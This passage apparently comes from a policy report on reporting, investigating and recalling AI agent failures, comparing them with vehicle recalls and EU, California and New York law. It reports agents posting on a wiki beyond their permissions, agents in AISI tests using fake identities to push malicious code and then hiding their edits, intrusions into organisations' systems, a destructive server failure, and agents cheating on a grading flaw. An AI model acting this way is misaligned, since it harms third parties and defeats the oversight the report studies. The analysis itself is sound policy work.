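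None of these repairs required a finding by anyone outside the company. Nolan reported widespread speculation that Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's quality to save scarce computing power. Anthropic said it never deliberately degraded its models and attributed the decline to the three changes. Its detailed explanation may well be complete, but users could not check it against internal records, whereas NHTSA could have demanded the equivalent documents from a carmaker. Governments may sometimes intervene. Pritchard (2026) reports in *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* that the US government had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, though parts of the story are contested.

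Users cannot learn from a public postmortem whether the fault affected them individually, as they could from a recall notice. Someone who used Claude Code in August 2025 could learn that about 30% of users had at least one message misrouted, but not whether their own code needed checking. A rollback also doesn't help someone who has already acted on bad advice from ChatGPT. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, but a voluntary rollback does not in itself oblige them to find and warn the people harmed.

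AI products have no equivalent of NHTSA's recall queries, so it was mostly up to the companies and their users to check whether the repairs worked. SaaStr wrote that Replit would move existing apps to separate databases automatically, but according to Replit's documentation, users with some older databases have to create the production database themselves when they publish.

In November 2026, months after OpenAI said it was preparing a fix for Codex, the user lasertiger reported another destructive failure in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. The user put the cost at more than $10,000. The agent was using a newer model, so the cause may have been different. OpenAI could compare its records of the two failures, but an outsider with only the user's post could not tell whether the July fix had failed.

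## Agent misbehaviour that no user was placed to report

The user whose server Codex wrecked in November 2026 could see the damage and knew which product had caused it. Someone who doesn't know both of these things is unlikely to complain to the right company, or at all. Earlier that year, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each ran tests in which agents did things on the open internet that nobody had asked for. The agents had no customers, and the outsiders they affected could not easily tell whose agents they were.

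### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the ten years before AI agents began posting there on 24 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They were doing timed research tasks and used the wiki to swap answers, although they apparently had permission only to read websites.

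The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June but took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages, at one point removing about 100 a day while the agents created about 400. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks.

Outsiders identified the agents only in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and other researchers found the pages while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Reuters published the story on 4 September, 103 days after the first post.

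OpenAI seems to have known much earlier. Visitors from its network first appeared on the site on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* cites two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story and kept it quiet.

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. A day later it acknowledged the "wiki incident" and, Satter reported, said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It had historically treated misbehaviour by its models as a research question to write up in technical publications, not as a security matter.

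Investigators soon found traces of the same agents on more than ten other sites. These included a school chemistry wiki and link shorteners run by two universities, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI said it was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

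### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times to measure how well seven AI models could solve it. It gave the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

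In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

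AISI knew how often it had run each model, so it had the exposure figures that complaints lack. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are uncertain because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which made it look impossible to solve within the rules.

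AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because AISI had set up nothing to monitor the test itself. OpenAI said the tests did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for shared standards for building and securing test environments, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

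The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared how AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic learned of incidents that they disclosed that summer. The table adds the wiki.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed first | How long after it began | Did the people affected notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents post on the German wiki | The moderator | Nine days | Yes, but as spam |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Hugging Face | Days | Yes |
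| Anthropic's agents enter the systems of three organisations | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | No |
| Agents in AISI's tests target real people | AISI | Less than four days | Some suspected the code |

Even Hugging Face, a technology company that detected the break-in itself, disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

### What complaints miss

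People harmed by someone else's agent may not know what to report or where, whereas a pedestrian who sees a robotaxi break the law can at least describe the car. About half the names on the wiki suggested a link with OpenAI, but anyone can type a name, and the researchers also used server records to make the connection. Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that they could not trace most of the new finds to any company.

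An agent can also hide what it did. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. User complaints, like the posts the Loss of Control Observatory collects, would mostly reveal failed attempts to hide misbehaviour.

Some harm is spread so thinly that no user notices it. Suppose a shopping agent favours certain sellers and overpays by 1%. A user who spends $300 through it loses only $3, but ten million such users lose $30 million in total. None of them would see a reason to complain, so a statistical alarm based on complaints would not go off. The developer could find the fault by comparing what the agent paid with other prices available at the time.

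When a developer uses agents internally, its staff may be the only people able to report them. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Outsiders can find only what agents leave in public, and Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

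### Searching the logs

Developers can look for misbehaviour without waiting for a complaint. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past test runs and found its three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs. None of the three organisations had detected the activity. Anthropic could find an incident from April only because it still had the records, and it apparently did not look until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

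Developers can also search customers' sessions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential tasks, such as deleting data, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

In another method, OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood worsened, and then check whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. OpenAI found misbehaviour roughly twice as often in these conversations as usual. If the usual rate were 1%, reviewers would have to read about 50 of these conversations to find one case, instead of 100 ordinary ones. This method could reveal irritations too minor for anyone to report, but not the shopping agent's overcharging, because its users would stay happy.

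Reviewers who rely on an agent's written reasoning could miss more misbehaviour as models change. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI found its Astra model's reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's. A record of the agent's actions is more dependable, provided the agent cannot alter it.

### Reports from other agents

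A developer's logs also cover only its own system. If one company's agent sends harmful instructions to another company's agent, the first company may never see the result. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting agents report incidents involving other agents. Such reports could be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

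Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the automatic marking, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Hesitated, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused, and protested or reported it | 24% |
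| Never learned of the flaw | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 (63%) objected. Some filed formal bug reports and proposed repairs. The objections had no effect because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel and the agents had no power to remove false solutions.

The result may not carry over to other settings, because agents that benefit from misbehaviour are less likely to report it. The agents in the experiment were competing for problems, so honest ones lost out when others cheated. On the wiki, agents helped each other cheat, and in AISI's tests one agent left public messages offering to work with others.

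Another problem is that agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers, which an attacker could use to distract investigators from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest filtering reports and linking each reporting agent to a real person or company. A developer could also treat a report only as a reason to check the logs.

### Tying an event to its cause

Once someone has reported an event, investigators need to know which system was running, what it had been told and what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into three kinds. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include an unclear request or a faulty tool. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a warning. The paper also sets out what an incident report should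 contain and what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Details of training, testing and safeguards, and a log of changes for each version |
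| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what it gives access to | Actions the agent attempted, information it received, how it gained access, and any errors |

For severe incidents, they also want developers to let investigators try to reproduce the failure through secure access to the same version of the system.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs and change records with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The flaw allowed a malicious email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but not why the assistant had followed the email's instructions. Without these records, outsiders could not properly judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

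A car's vehicle identification number is a simpler form of this record. It stays with the car for life, and investigators can use it to look up the model and find other cars built the same way. An agent's behaviour can change between sessions with its model version, instructions or tools, so an equivalent number would have to lead to a record of all three at the time of the event.

Chan and colleagues propose IDs for individual running copies of an agent, which could be linked to a responsible person or company much as a licence plate is. If the wiki's records had contained such IDs, the moderator could have reported the agents without knowing who ran them. But an agent must not be able to choose or discard its own ID, since the agent in AISI's test invented identities freely. Websites would also have to recognise the IDs, and a neglected hobby site might never be set up to do so.

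An agent's log resembles a car's event data recorder, but it can cover an entire session instead of only the seconds before a severe crash. It can therefore contain evidence of hidden or thinly spread harm even when nothing seemed to go wrong. However, an agent may have access to the records that investigators need. Lowenstein Sandler recommends considering whether agents need permission to edit such records at all, and keeping a separate log that nobody can alter.

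### The privacy objection

Complete logs would include the contracts, medical letters and private emails that users give their agents, along with information about people who never agreed to use one. The longer a developer keeps the logs, the more data a thief could steal or an employee could misuse.

Ezell and colleagues propose redacting incident reports and sharing full logs only with investigators who need them. They would have developers keep everything for a short initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigation. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's ID need not reveal its user to the public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and disclose it only to authorised parties.

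Keeping logs for only a short initial period works badly when nobody complains. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a 30-day limit had applied to the agents on the wiki, their last logs would have expired on 22 July, a month before the researchers found the posts. With a 90-day limit, the first day's logs would still have expired by late August.

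Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money, even if nobody has reported a problem. Developers could also delete a session's text early but keep a short record of the agent's version, the time and the tools used. That would be less intrusive, though a list of the websites an agent visited could still reveal a user's illness or debts.

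Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They argue that limiting these agreements to approved customers could reduce deliberate misuse, but vetting customers would do less to prevent an agent from misbehaving on its own.

Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping logs of internal tests, because those logs don't have to contain any customer's data. OpenAI and AISI could keep complete records of tests like these for years with little risk to anyone's privacy.

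## Laws on reporting AI incidents and withdrawing AI systems

A developer that keeps complete logs can still find a serious failure in them and tell nobody. Three laws require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the EU law lets an authority order a company to withdraw an AI system.

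### Who must report, and by when

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One applies to providers of high-risk systems, which either have listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring or are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The other applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California and New York regulate "frontier" developers, whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

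| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident | A serious incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
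| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | None in the act | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who can order withdrawal | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | The European Commission | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 in practice | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

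The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems probably won't cover any system until 2 December 2027, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

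Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers update agents often, so regulators will have to decide which updates are significant.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert on the law firm Wiley's site, lists it among the marked differences between the two states' laws. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying its decision.

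However, a company that never searches its logs may never learn those facts. The EU's 15-day deadline also starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest intrusion by its agents into another organisation's systems, and a 72-hour deadline would not have made it search sooner. NHTSA's "should have known" standard is stricter because it can also apply to a company that overlooked evidence in its own files.

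New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

### What counts as a reportable incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" with at least one of these results, whether direct or indirect:

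- a death, or "serious harm to a person's health";
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- a breach of EU legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems should apply this. An AI system causes harm indirectly if, for example, it misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. Harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" counts, but harm from users' unexpected errors does not. Courts similarly distinguished ordinary from gross abuse in the truck wheels case.

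The EU draft describes the reporting duty as an "early warning system" for spotting harmful patterns. NHTSA's early warning reports include ordinary consumer complaints and warranty repairs, which can rise before anyone is hurt. The EU duty covers serious incidents, which have already done harm, so its warnings will often come later.

New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

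- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

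The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evaded the control of its developer or user. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

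The deception clause is the only one of the four that does not require harm, but it covers only deception of the developer. Many of the incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory collected involved agents misleading their users, which the clause would not cover. The agents that took over the German wiki injured nobody, so California's law would have required OpenAI to report the takeover only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

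### Who can order a correction or withdrawal

Under the AI Act, withdrawing a system stops its further supply, while recalling it also takes copies already in use out of service. For an agent that runs on its developer's servers, the two could have the same effect.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, they can do so only if the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the EU AI Act and, if it doesn't, tells the company what to correct. If the company does too little, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, withdraw or recall the system, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

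According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), this procedure covers only high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the act's transparency rules and also present a risk.

The July 2026 amendment moved supervision of many of the best-known agents from national authorities to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises any system whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code appear to fit this description. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model generally stays under national supervision.

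The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and order a company to keep data that might otherwise be deleted. It can order a correction, withdrawal or recall. If a company ignores a binding order, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also accept a company's promise to fix a problem, make the promise binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks it or gave misleading information. NHTSA's recall queries serve a similar purpose.

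Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use this power and to fine providers that refuse.

The EU rules also require the provider of a high-risk system, after reporting a serious incident, to tell the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates and changes to log files as examples. A developer that wanted to roll back the system to find the cause would have to give notice first, but would not need permission. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, whereas ODI's target for a preliminary evaluation is 120 days.

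New York's act has no equivalent of these orders. The act's new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can receive reports and make rules about them. The attorney general can sue for penalties. California also relies on penalties.

### An agent that deletes data for 400 users

Suppose a developer sells an office agent built on its own frontier model. In March 2027 it releases an update, and the agent deletes business data belonging to 400 users in the EU, California and New York. Nobody is injured. Half the users have no backup, and the losses average $50,000 per user, or $20 million in total.

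The developer would not have to report this in California or New York. The losses are a fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold, and would have to average more than $2.5 million per user to exceed it. It is also unclear whether 400 deletions caused by one update would count as a "single incident". Sidhu and colleagues describe whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many as an open problem in the field.

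The EU's duty for high-risk systems would not apply either. An office agent is not normally on the list of high-risk uses, and the rules for high-risk systems would not yet be in force. The agent would also be unlikely to qualify later as a safety component of a product, because the July amendment excludes functions that only assist users, automate work or add convenience.

The duty for general-purpose models is the most likely to apply, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent is high-risk. The developer would have to report to the AI Office if the deletions were "serious harm to property". The EU definition doesn't mention data, although property can be intangible under New York's act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A permanently deleted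 database would meet the first test, but the second is hard to apply to a company's own customer records, which have no purchase price. The draft was also written for high-risk systems and does not cover the duty for general-purpose models.

An order to withdraw the agent is less likely than a duty to report the deletions. Lost business files do not endanger anyone's health or safety. A lawyer could argue that the deletions violated users' fundamental rights, which in the EU include the right to property, but the agent would probably still fall outside the Article 79 procedure. The AI Office could order a correction only if it found that the developer had broken one of the act's rules. The Commission could in principle ask the developer to withdraw the underlying model, but 400 deletions would be a weak reason to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

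Small changes to the facts would alter some of these answers.

| Additional fact | California and New York | EU duty for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tells users their files are safe | Still no report, because it deceived users and not the developer | No change |
| The agent disables the developer's monitoring by deception | Report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No change |
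| A clinic loses patient records and a patient dies as a result | Report if the deletion was a "loss of control" | Report |
| Losses exceed $1 billion | Report if this was a single incident and the agent evaded control | Report if data count as property |

US vehicle law would not treat the deletions as a safety defect either. If a car's software only erased the contents of its owner's phone, NHTSA could not order a recall, though it would publish the owner's complaint. Users of the agent could sue under other laws, and EU data protection rules could require a separate report if the deleted files contained personal data.

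### What happens to complaints from the public

All three laws give the public a way to report problems, but they treat these reports differently from companies' reports.

| Report | Must an authority read it? | Must an authority pool it with others? | Must an authority publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, complaint from the public | It must take the complaint into account | No | No |
| EU, company report on a high-risk system | Yes | National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident | No |
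| California and New York, report from the public | No | Only if the office has reviewed it | Only as part of anonymised totals, if reviewed |
| California and New York, report from a developer | Yes | Yes, once a year | Only as part of anonymised totals |

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone may complain if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). Identifying an infringement is harder than describing what went wrong. One of the 400 users would know that the agent had deleted a database, but probably not which rule, if any, the developer had broken. The AI Office can use its powers after a complaint. It must answer a national authority's request for action within four months, but the amendment sets no such deadline for answering an individual.

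New York's office will use its form to ask the person reporting why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. NHTSA's staff make that kind of legal judgement themselves, based on the owner's description. The New York office "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, and California's law makes the same distinction. If New York's office chose not to read public reports, the yearly summary it must produce from 2028 could omit them.

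Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, so outsiders will not be able to search the reports for problems the office overlooked. The Wisconsin trooper was able to do this with NHTSA's complaints about the Cobalt.

New York also requires developers to publish a way to contact them. The law does not require developers to count the complaints they receive or pass them on to the state, so 400 users could complain to a developer without the state learning of it.

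### The case for adverse-event reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned in September 2024, argues for adverse-event reporting. In such a system, a government collects reports of harm from companies and users to find patterns. The report cites the systems for reporting vehicle defects and vaccine side effects as precedents.

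Bommasani and colleagues argue mainly that regulators can learn from incident reports about harms they did not predict, because users can report anything that happens to them, while a safety test has to specify a danger in advance. Companies can also act on patterns in the reports before an accident becomes expensive, and they pay for reporting only when something goes wrong. The paper recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The findings would go to agencies that already regulate the relevant field, which could often act without a new AI law.

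They also recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it later. That makes reports more consistent, but it weakens the main argument, because a narrow list is likely to leave out unexpected harms. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by requiring reports on only a short list of harms while accepting voluntary reports about any failure. California and New York applied the same narrow definition to both compulsory and voluntary reports.

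Another of their suggestions fits poorly with the record of AI failures. They say a government could exempt developers from some compulsory reporting if the developers test thoroughly before release and publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested updates that users later found to be faulty, so a developer that tests thoroughly can still have faults to report.

Sidhu and colleagues examined the rules and reporting schemes that existed a year later, and found that they disagreed on basic matters. Only some definitions include near misses, although established safety fields routinely collect reports of them. The Commission's draft reporting form has a field for an incident's "end date", but doesn't specify whether this means when the harm stopped or when the company fixed the system. The draft form concentrates on harm to users, while the OECD's proposed form also covers other groups.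 The OECD's form would therefore be better suited to a case where an agent harmed someone other than its user, such as the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list.

They also found a lack of standard requirements for monitoring. A company can report only what it detects, and automatic monitoring misses a lot. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Yet they found little research on how to help the public report failures they don't understand technically. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting form.

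### Objections

Authorities could receive more reports than they can read. The Commission's draft says that limiting the duty to serious incidents filters out reports that need no action. Bommasani and colleagues warn that broad reporting criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". They also note that one compulsory US scheme for reporting cyberattacks could cost billions of dollars over ten years. But under-reporting is common even where reporting is compulsory, and a high threshold adds to it. The shopping agent's $30 million in hidden overcharges would not reach New York's threshold.

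Developers could instead send regulators totals, such as the number of sessions and complaints for each version of an agent. Regulators would then have less to read and would know how much each version is used, which outsiders can't otherwise tell. Totals alone would not be enough, since NHTSA found complaint totals among the least useful parts of manufacturers' reports.

Companies also worry that an incident report might reveal trade secrets, such as how a model works, or show how to attack it. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that a company can give more sensitive details to the government in confidence. New York lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state could have applied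 this narrower safeguard to incident reports instead of exempting them all from disclosure.

The hardest objection is that a defect is difficult to define in a system that people can use for almost anything. The Commission's draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, or to match the performance stated in the provider's technical documents. This definition works for a system that reads X-rays, because its provider can state an error rate. The provider of a general-purpose agent could promise very little, and the failures users encountered would then rarely contradict the documents.

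The 1975 wheels ruling avoided this problem by judging the wheels on how people could be expected to use them, even beyond GM's stated load limits. A regulator could similarly ask whether an agent often deletes files that users have told it to keep. That test would cover clear instructions, but for ambiguous requests the regulator would still need to compare the agent with similar ones, as in the X-car case.
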